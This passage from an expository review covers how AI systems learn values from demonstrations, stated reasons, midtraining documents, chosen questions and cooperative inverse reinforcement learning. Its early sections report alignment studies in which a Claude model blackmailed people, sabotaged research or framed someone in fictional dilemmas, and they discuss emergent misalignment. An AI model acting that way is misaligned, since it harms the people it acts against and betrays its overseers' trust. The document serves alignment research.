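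The theory of teaching makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 gave any evidence about which motive was right. A few examples can therefore determine which motive a model learns, even among thousands of others, and if they are chosen carelessly the model can learn the wrong one. The mistake would also have been hard to notice, because the altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The setting is simple and most conditions had only one training run, but the pattern held across three models and a wide range of midtraining sizes.

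### Showing the action or giving the reason

Including the reason for an action is another way to deal with ambiguous demonstrations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In three tests based on fictional workplace dilemmas, the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

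The team began with about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. They then regenerated the responses with instructions encouraging the assistant to reason about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again avoided the harmful option in every transcript, but now it usually explained why. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

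A different kind of dataset, with only three million tokens (short pieces of text), matched the result of about 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas. In these conversations, the user, rather than the assistant, faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

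The model trained on the advice also did best on a broad automated test of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on close copies of the test dilemmas mainly improved behaviour in those dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such copies, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

One explanation is that an action fits many rules, and a stated reason eliminates most of them. An owner who says "that rug was my grandmother's" tells the robot more than any number of detours around it would. But Anthropic's comparison changed more than whether reasons were given, and the extra instructions and rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways.

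In a smaller experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to box its answers to mathematics questions, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. With examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it did so 94.5% of the time. But a neutral sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set, still produced 62.5%. They have no explanation for this result, so some of the apparent effect of a reason may come from something else in the text.

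### Documents about values

Midtraining documents can act like a Bayesian learner's prior by making a language model more likely to interpret later demonstrations in some ways than in others. In model spec midtraining, a method from 2026, developers write a specification of the model's values, generate many documents about it and train the model on them before showing it any demonstrations. De la Fuente and Conmy studied one case, in which the specification taught a philosophy of impermanence that should make a model less inclined to misbehave in its own interest. They found that later, harmless fine-tuning could erase the trained behaviour, but it survived better in midtrained models than in models trained on demonstrations alone.

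Evidence is mixed on how far the effects of such documents generalize. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. The two copies differed in the expected direction on questions close to the documents, but they did not differ significantly in more realistic tests where they acted as agents.

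The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's documents described what fictional AIs did in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's also explained the principles behind the behaviour. Anthropic then added harmlessness training, which OpenAI deliberately left out.

Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can replace demonstrations altogether. Their midtraining documents covered all seven clauses of a charter, but their fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Models learned those five fully, even without the documents. For the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the team removed every worked example of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

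### Predicting what else will change

Training on one value often changes others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the training domains (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). The effects of harmful training can spread too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the effect on a prompt weakens the further that prompt lies from the training examples in the model's internal representations.

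Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects across 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding a preachy tone. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four models on examples of that value alone, then tested every copy on all 66 values in scenarios where two values conflicted. A score of 1 means the training made a model follow a value in every test, 0 means it changed nothing, and −1 means it made the model stop following the value entirely.

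One of the models, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers, scored an average of 0.33 on the value in its training examples. Its scores on the other values averaged 0.18, ignoring sign. The lowest score was −0.79, meaning that training on one value had reduced the model's adherence to another by about four fifths.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict such effects. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the measured effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activations as it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. The second premise of the argument for human-chosen examples was that the teacher knows how the learner will generalise. For language models, developers can so far predict this only in part, and hardly at all from the wording of the values they want to teach.

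## Learning a reward function with chosen questions

An owner can rarely predict how a robot will generalise from her examples, but the robot can work out what it is still unsure about and ask her. It might ask what she would do in one situation, request a demonstration from a particular starting point, or show her two ways of doing a task and ask which she prefers. The robot scores each possible question using a formula called an acquisition function, then asks the one with the highest score.

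### Four ways to score a question

In the earlier birthday card example, keeping the card scores 2 for a sentimental owner and −1 for a tidy one, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The robot can ask whether to keep the card (the card question), or whether a card that stays should go at the left or the right end of the shelf (the shelf question). The two kinds of owner would give firm and opposite answers to the card question. Neither cares which end the card goes at, so both would answer the shelf question at random.

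The expected information gain of a question is

H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and w is the owner's reward weights. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of the answer. The second measures how unsure the answer would still be if the robot knew the reward function, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. The card question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit and the shelf question scores 1 − 1 = 0, because an answer about the shelf says nothing about which owner the robot has.

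Volume removal scores a question by how much of the robot's belief the answer is expected to eliminate. With two possible answers, the score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the predicted probability of one of them. The card and shelf questions both score 0.5. If the robot becomes 70% confident that the owner is sentimental, the card question drops to 0.42 while the shelf question stays at 0.5, so the robot asks the shelf question, which is useless. This happens because volume removal measures the belief before rescaling it. An answer that is a coin toss halves the weight of every hypothesis, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores all of it.

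Action entropy goes back to Lopes, Melo and Montesano, who introduced active learning to IRL in 2009. Later papers usually describe it as asking about the situation where the robot is least sure what the person would do, which uses only the first term of the information gain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the original score as uncertainty about the probabilities with which the person picks each action. That version would give the shelf question a score of zero, but it can favour situations where the robot already knows what to do. If filing a certain letter is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7 to the owner, and binning it is worth 1, the robot should file it either way, yet the letter scores 1 bit. A second letter, for which filing and binning are each independently worth 3 with a probability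 of 90% and 2 otherwise, scores only 0.86 bits, even though the robot may not know which action is better.

Value at risk measures how much reward the robot's current plan could lose. The robot calculates the loss under each reward function it considers possible and takes a bad case, such as the 95th percentile. If it is 70% sure that the owner is sentimental, it plans to keep the card. There is a 30% chance that this loses her 1, so the 95th percentile loss is 1. For the shelf, the loss is 0 whichever reward function is correct.

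| Score, with a 70% chance of a sentimental owner | Card question | Shelf question |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy (uncertainty about the answer) | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Information gain | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| Value at risk | 1 | 0 |

Ties like the one about the shelf can stop a robot from learning at all. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the robot can never leave, so every action there is equally good. A method that scores starting points by action entropy chose the jail for every demonstration, and the robot learned nothing useful. With two methods based on information gain, the robot found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

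### Easy questions

The second term of the information gain also measures how hard a question is for the person. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. Volume removal favours splitting the range in half, so the robot asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anybody could notice. They also prove that showing a person the same movement twice achieves the highest possible volume-removal score. They think the method has worked in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on one that scores slightly lower but is more useful.

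They compared the two scores in experiments with people. Fifteen participants used simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and 12 watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, mixed in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people said they could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, participants saw the behaviour the robot had learned from each set of answers, and on average they preferred the one learned through information gain.

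So the easier questions did not impair learning. The study was small, though, and participants began by ranking the relevant features, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. People who had not first thought about their priorities might have found both kinds of question harder.

Information gain also depends on the robot's model of how people answer. The card question yields a full bit only if the owner always answers according to her reward function. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, it yields 0.30 bits. A robot that overestimates her reliability will infer too much from each answer and may stop asking too soon.

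Bıyık and colleagues give a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stops once the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. Under their assumptions, continuing in the hope of better questions later never helps, because a question can't become more informative as the robot learns more. The rule doesn't specify how to convert a minute of the owner's time into bits.

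In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards. The robot can choose better questions once it has seen the demonstrations, whereas its owner would give the same demonstrations at any time. A demonstration can also carry much more information than a choice between two options, which carries at most one bit. In the car example, the buyer likewise starts by showing the robot one acceptable car, which saves it a long blind search.

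### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Even a clear, easy question can be a waste of time. In the six-cell room, the robot should go round the rug whether the rug's penalty is 3 or 10 times that of a floor cell. Suppose the robot considers these two penalties equally likely. A question about an imaginary, longer detour could settle which is right, and would be worth a full bit. A robot that chose questions by information alone would ask it before the card question, which is worth 0.88 bits, even though only the answer about the card might change what the robot does in that room.

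Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore let the designer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies an alignment metric f(w, w′), which is high when two sets of weights lead to similar results. The score of a question is

E_answer[ E_{w, w′}[ f(w, w′) ] ],

where w and w′ are two independent samples from the belief the robot would hold after hearing the answer. Ideally, the robot would compare its weights with the owner's true ones. Since it doesn't know those, it compares its own remaining guesses with each other and asks the question that should bring them closest to agreement.

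If f measures whether two reward functions lead to the same routes in the six-cell room, penalties of 3 and 10 already do, so the rug question gains nothing. If the robot will later work in the larger room with the table, the designer can compute f there instead, where the two penalties lead to different routes and the question is worth asking.

Ellis and colleagues tried three metrics for comparing reward functions. One tests whether the two functions predict the same answers to comparisons, another tests whether they rank behaviours alike, and the third is an established distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers tested the learned reward on a different model of arm. The new scores beat ordinary information gain in this task and the two others. All the answers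 came from simulated people whose choices matched their reward function about 95% of the time. The designer also has to know in advance where the robot will work, as does a teacher choosing demonstrations that carry over to new places.

### How close questions come to good teaching

Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm, SCOT, is a benchmark for these scores because it chooses demonstrations with full access to the reward function. They ran the comparison on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. At each step, a learner chose a cell and received a perfect demonstration from it. Brown and Niekum then computed the most probable reward function and measured how much reward the resulting policy lost.

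All the questioning strategies did about equally well at first. After more questions, information gain and value at risk did better than action entropy, which ended up no better than picking cells at random. Value at risk did almost as well as SCOT's sequence.

This is a much smaller gap than in the car example. One likely reason is that each answer was a whole demonstration. A robot that asks about a price can hear only "yes" or "no", but a robot that asks for a route can learn something from every turn, so it matters less if it picked the starting cell without knowing the target. The benchmark also favoured value at risk in one respect, since it measured lost reward, which is what that score tries to limit. (Brown and Niekum had helped to develop it.)

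*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the value-at-risk score, compares that score with action entropy in a grid example. After a first question about a cell on the right-hand side of the grid, the robot using action entropy asked about another cell next to the same blue terrain. But every route from that side has to cross blue terrain, so a second demonstration there couldn't affect what the robot should do. The robot using value at risk asked about a new terrain instead.

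Bajgar and colleagues point out that value at risk has a weakness too. A large possible loss from one starting point may come from a decision several steps later. If the robot can ask about only one action at a time, it should ask about that later decision, but using value at risk may lead it to ask about the starting point instead. Their method estimates how much an answer should reveal about whether the robot's planned action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. One version gives more weight to the states the robot expects to visit often.

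The tests of these methods used simulated people who sometimes made mistakes. In random ten-by-ten grids with only two possible starting cells, the weighted version reached a policy with no loss within 50 questions, ahead of value at risk and of information gain about the reward itself. In eight-by-eight grids where the robot could start anywhere, all three performed about equally well. Action entropy improved little after about 50 questions, because it kept selecting states where several actions were almost equally good.

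Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions needed to find a policy that is probably close to the best. Earlier work had not proved such a limit for people who make mistakes. The limit is very loose. For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, their formula gives more than 20 billion questions to reach the accuracy they achieved with 50.

### Choosing where to watch

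Even better questions about one room cannot reveal a preference that never affects behaviour there, such as whether the penalty for crossing the rug is 3 or 10. But if the robot can move the furniture, it can make the detour around the rug longer or shorter. Whether the owner crosses the rug or goes round it shows whether the penalty for crossing is smaller or larger than the penalty for the detour, so the robot can find the rug's penalty by binary search.

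Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a learner can discover this way. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. First, some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, for instance when one is double the other, or when one adds the same amount to every state and the task has no end point. Amin and Singh regard these as different ways of writing the same incentives. Second, some reward functions differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the environment the learner has watched. The learner can tell these apart by watching behaviour in new environments.

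Their example is a maze in which a person always takes the shortest path to a location x. The person may find only x rewarding, or may also find a second location, y, rewarding, but less so. The learner moves some walls and sees the person go to y. Another maze shows that the person prefers y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

If the learner can design any environment, it can measure the reward of every state. It first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which each environment pairs up states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. In each remaining state, it then lets the person choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent, it places each state on a scale from worst to best.

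The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the allowed error. With 100 states and an allowed error of one in a thousand, this is about 24 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and ten to adjust the odds. But the learner has to see what the person would do in every state of each environment, so the total is closer to 2,400 choices. The number of environments, like the number of examples, can greatly understate the person's work.

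Few robots could rearrange a home so freely, and Amin and Singh call this unrealistic. They also studied a learner that could only add or remove walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the learner's largest error in valuing a square averaged more than 5, even with the best of the many settings they tried.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a later version in which the person has the same underlying values in every task, and each task adds a reward that the robot knows. For example, an autonomous car may earn a known reward for parking, while its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbours. By raising or lowering the known reward and watching when the person's choice changes, the robot can learn the size of the unknown reward as well as its relative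 value. Only a constant added to the reward of every state remains undetermined.

The number of demonstrations a robot needs depends heavily on who picks the tasks. A robot that picks its own needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. If the tasks are picked for it, the robot acts as well as it can, and the person demonstrates only when it makes a significant mistake. In the worst case, it will make at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) such mistakes, and Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most about d² · log(d/ε). This robot can behave well without ever identifying the reward function. For example, if the same task keeps arriving, it can copy the first demonstration.

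The robot is also limited in what it can learn if it controls only the added reward and not the room. For example, if every possible route passes equally often through the same doorway, nothing the owner does can show how she feels about the doorway.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a noisily rational person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward function up to a constant. The person's mistakes help, because how often they pick the worse option shows how much worse they consider it. The proof assumes that these frequencies are known exactly, but a real robot would have to estimate them from many observations.

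A learner can also use a new environment to check a reward function someone has already written. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a 2021 method by He and Dragan in which the learner looks for an unusual environment where the person's proposed reward function would fail, and the person then revises the function. An owner who had never thought about what the rug was worth might notice the problem once she saw the robot drive over it.

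### Choosing comparisons and questions for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so they could in principle use the same scores to choose which pairs to show. Ellis and colleagues tested part of this idea on Reddit comments. Their learner asked for comparisons between comments in a forum for veterinary questions, then judged comments in a philosophy forum. Its reward function was a weighted sum of measures such as readability, tone and relevance. The alignment metrics again did better than information gain. The answers to the learner's questions came from 50 randomly generated sets of weights, each representing a person's view of good writing, and the experiment did not train a language model. The researchers leave reward functions with as many parameters as a neural network to future work.

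Choosing one question at a time is also slow, because the person has to wait after each answer while the learner updates its belief and searches for the next question. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, choose a batch of comparisons at once, which several people can answer in parallel. That would suit a model that is slow to retrain. But the comparisons that score as most informative are often nearly the same, and once somebody has answered one, the rest add little, so their method looks for comparisons that are both informative and different from one another. The learner is likely to need more comparisons in total with larger batches, because it chooses each comparison without knowing the answers to the others in the batch.

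A language model can also ask its questions in ordinary words. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one to learn a person's taste in films. They started from complete written profiles and removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each piece, a larger model wrote a question whose answer would supply it. They then trained a smaller model to read an incomplete profile and ask the question that would fill the next gap. The smaller model learned to ask broad questions, such as which genres somebody likes, before asking about particular directors, and it recovered more accurate profiles than it had before training.

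The model learns a good order for its questions from examples instead of calculating the value of each question, so it needs no explicit list of reward functions and no formula for how people answer. In the test, however, a second language model played the user instead of a person. It had the full profile and instructions to say "I don't know" when the profile had no answer. A language model had also written the profiles, by summarising people's film ratings. This simulated user has fixed tastes, can describe them and never changes them because of a question.

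## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where both sides act

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a robot learns while it and its owner work together. The robot can ask about what the owner's demonstrations leave out instead of only watching them, and the owner, who isn't limited to answering questions, can point out what the robot has failed to ask. Later papers often call such games assistance games.

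### Two players and one payoff

A CIRL game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. Besides the states, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, it has

- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- reward parameters θ, which never change and which only the human can see;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which scores the state s together with the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R;
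- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.

At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action and then see each other's action. Both receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

Teaching and asking can both raise the expected reward, although the definition mentions neither. Suppose the robot in the birthday card example thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner is sentimental, in which case keeping the card scores 2, and a 30% chance that its owner is tidy, in which case keeping it scores −1. If the robot keeps the card without asking, its expected reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If it asks first, it can keep the card for a sentimental owner and bin it for a tidy one, which raises the expected reward to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0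 = 1.4. The robot should therefore ask if interrupting its owner reduces the reward by less than 0.3.

The owner has a similar reason to teach, because her payoff includes whatever the robot does next. If she is tidy and the robot is about to keep the card, she stands to lose 1. Binning a similar card in front of the robot is worthwhile if it changes the robot's plan and lowers her payoff by less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the theory of optimal teaching, where the objective is efficient learning. In CIRL, learning matters only as far as it improves the work, and whatever a lesson or question takes away from the task counts against it.

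### Planning over the robot's beliefs

The best pair of policies is hard to compute because each policy depends on the other. When two partners each have private information, general methods can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single agent. They introduce a coordinator that sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator sees her action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent that can't see the whole state. Each hidden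 state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so 100 states of the world and six possible reward functions make 600 hidden states.

The players therefore need no record of the past beyond the robot's current belief about θ. There is always a best pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on that belief and the current state, and the human's depend only on those two and θ.

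### Paperclips and staples

Because the robot acts on its belief, the human's most informative action may differ from the one that is best in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a two-move game. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

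The robot has no further chance to learn, so it should act as if θ equaled m, the mean of its belief. Ninety paperclips are then worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. The mixed batch is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the robot expects an expert demonstration, in which the human makes whatever is worth most on her own turn. She would make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When this robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. It makes 90 paperclips when it sees two paperclips, and 50 of each when it sees one of each.

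Now let θ be 0.49.

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The same comparison shows when she should make one of each. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. These values are equal when θ = 41/92. Similarly, making two paperclips leads to a total worth 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies in [41/92, 51/92], or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554.

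So expert demonstration is not the best response to a robot that expects it. The robot has no reason to change its own policy in response to the human's new one, so each policy is the best response to the other. If the human makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ is below 41/92, and making 90 staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, the average θ is still 0.5.

Averaged over all values of θ, however, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because the human changes her choice in just 11% of cases and often gains little when she does.

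### Instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task. A human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and then the robot moved on its own from a random cell. The reward in each cell depended on its distance from 3 or 10 fixed points, each with a random weight between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights with an IRL method that assumes the human is noisily rational.

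In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there. The robot learned where that area was but little else. For an instructive demonstration, the simulated human instead chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) gives the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ gives the totals the robot would expect if the weights were θ. The first term is the reward the path earns, and the second is a penalty, scaled by η, for misleading the robot. In the same example, the instructive path visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the truth.

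Over 500 random sets of weights, instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: how much reward the robot lost, how far its inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the two sets of rewards differed. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because 3 are easier to teach.

The human taught best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in her behaviour. A robot that expects purely random behaviour learns nothing from any path. Expecting perfect behaviour also limits what the human can teach, because many different rewards lead to the same best path and she cannot signal which one is hers. Unlike a real owner, the simulated human had the advantage of knowing exactly how the robot would interpret her path.

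### Solving larger games

The coordinator's problem has few hidden states but a huge number of actions, because each action includes a complete rule for the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid most of them. In its test game, a human and a robot cook together, but only the human knows the recipe. At every step, each player adds one ingredient or waits, and both earn a reward of 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, the human has three options for each of six possible recipes, which makes 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. Combined with the robot's three options, these give the coordinator 2,187 actions to compare at every step.

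Malik and colleagues' algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so it has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the algorithm can work out her best action for each θ directly, without considering other rules for choosing her actions. That leaves only the robot's three actions to compare, and the solution is still optimal. With three recipes, the computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.31 seconds. The new algorithm can also allow for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how valuable each action is.

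In these solutions, the human teaches the robot, though nobody programmed the teaching in. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because otherwise she would have added tomatoes. In the simulations with three ingredients, the two always made the right dish. When the human acted as if she were alone and the robot used ordinary IRL, they failed up to half the time.

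Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot on a computer. The participants knew which robot expected them to teach it. With two to four recipes, the robots did about equally well, but with five the CIRL robot was significantly better. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, which suggests that people may teach without being asked to. But most participants had a technical background, and each game lasted only two steps.

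### Asking only what matters

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that a robot should learn what a person wants as part of the task, not in a separate stage beforehand. Shah later explained on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that if one part of a system learns the reward function and another part acts on it, the learning part has no information about which preferences will matter. A household robot built this way might ask its owner when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens landed. All the answers would reveal something about her reward function, but the last is unlikely to affect what the robot does.

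In an assistance game, as in the birthday card example, the value of an answer is only the amount it adds to the expected reward, so the robot can wait to ask about aliens until a landing becomes likely. Ellis and colleagues' method needs a designer to specify which differences between reward functions matter, but in an assistance game the robot's own plans determine this.

The robot can also plan around answers it doesn't have yet, which it couldn't do if it had to finish learning before it started to act. In Shah's example, it has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and hasn't said which filling she wants. Since every pie needs the same crust, the robot can make that first and ask about the filling when she gets home. Or it might see her collecting ingredients and fetch the mixing bowl.

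Shah's argument describes an ideal agent. To behave exactly like that agent, a robot would have to keep updating a probability for every possible reward function, which he acknowledges is computationally intractable.

### Helping people build houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that an approximate solution can still be useful in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. In this game, a player builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft with an assistant that can't see the plan. Both earn a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one for each mistake.

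Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to respond to it, rather than searching for the best pair of policies. Fixing the human model leaves a POMDP for the assistant alone. A standard reinforcement learning method did badly because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose what the assistant should do.

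The choice of human model greatly affected the results. Models that only tried to earn a high reward, including one close to noisily rational, built much faster than real people and predicted their moves poorly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players. When one of these models played the human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3%.

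Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with a human expert. On average, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than on their own. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

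Each participant had a blueprint of the house, so the study tested help with a goal the person already knew in full. Laidlaw and colleagues also outline a version for language models, which they leave to future work, where the actions are chat messages and the hidden goal is a written task description. Clarifying questions would be useful there because the model would be rewarded for completing the task over a whole conversation.

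### The problem of coordination

The main objection to CIRL is that its best pair of policies depends on a prior agreement that no real person and machine have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution assumes the two players coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and they call programming both players to follow such a plan "clearly infeasible in reality". They left open how two independent players could arrive at compatible policies. In the cooking game, the robot can interpret waiting as "sandwich" only because a single computation produced both policies. Someone who wanted soup but paused to check the recipe would mislead the robot.

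A shared payoff doesn't determine which signals the players use. Suppose the players in the office supplies game follow a reversed code, where two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If θ is 0.1, the human makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 staples, and the total is 81.2. The natural code, where two staples mean "make staples", would earn 82.8, but neither player can do better by switching alone. If only the human switches, she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total falls to 10.8.

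Training two artificial agents together avoids this problem but doesn't solve it for people. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes an experiment in which both agents earned rewards for collecting the right kind of object, but only one knew which kind. By the end of training, the other agent was earning nearly all of the joint reward. But it had learned to interpret signals from a partner that trained alongside it, and a person might give quite different ones.

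One way to reduce the need for an agreement is to learn from data how people behave, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. The assistant's performance then depends on how well the learned model of human behavior matches its actual user. Another way is to limit how far the human and the robot reason about each other's reasoning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses this approach to compute a robot's strategy fast enough to use during the interaction. The method is exact for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

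*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection more directly by letting the two sides learn to coordinate over many rounds. In each round, the human sees θ, which may have changed since the last round, and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward. The human's algorithm uses her past preferences to compute a joint plan and carries out her half of it. It seldom changes the plan, which gives the assistant time to find its half by trial and error.

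In the long run, the human and the assistant are guaranteed about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. Progress towards the 63% may be slow, since halving the maximum shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the two start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to policies for the assistant, halving the maximum shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

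This shows that two independent learners can coordinate without first agreeing on a code, but the proof assumes that the human also follows an algorithm. A real person would have to compute a joint plan and stick to it, and the assistant would need a numerical reward after every round. The guarantee also requires that the human's preferences don't depend on earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if they do, there are fundamental limits on how well the two can learn to work together.

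## Whether a learner should assume that it is being taught

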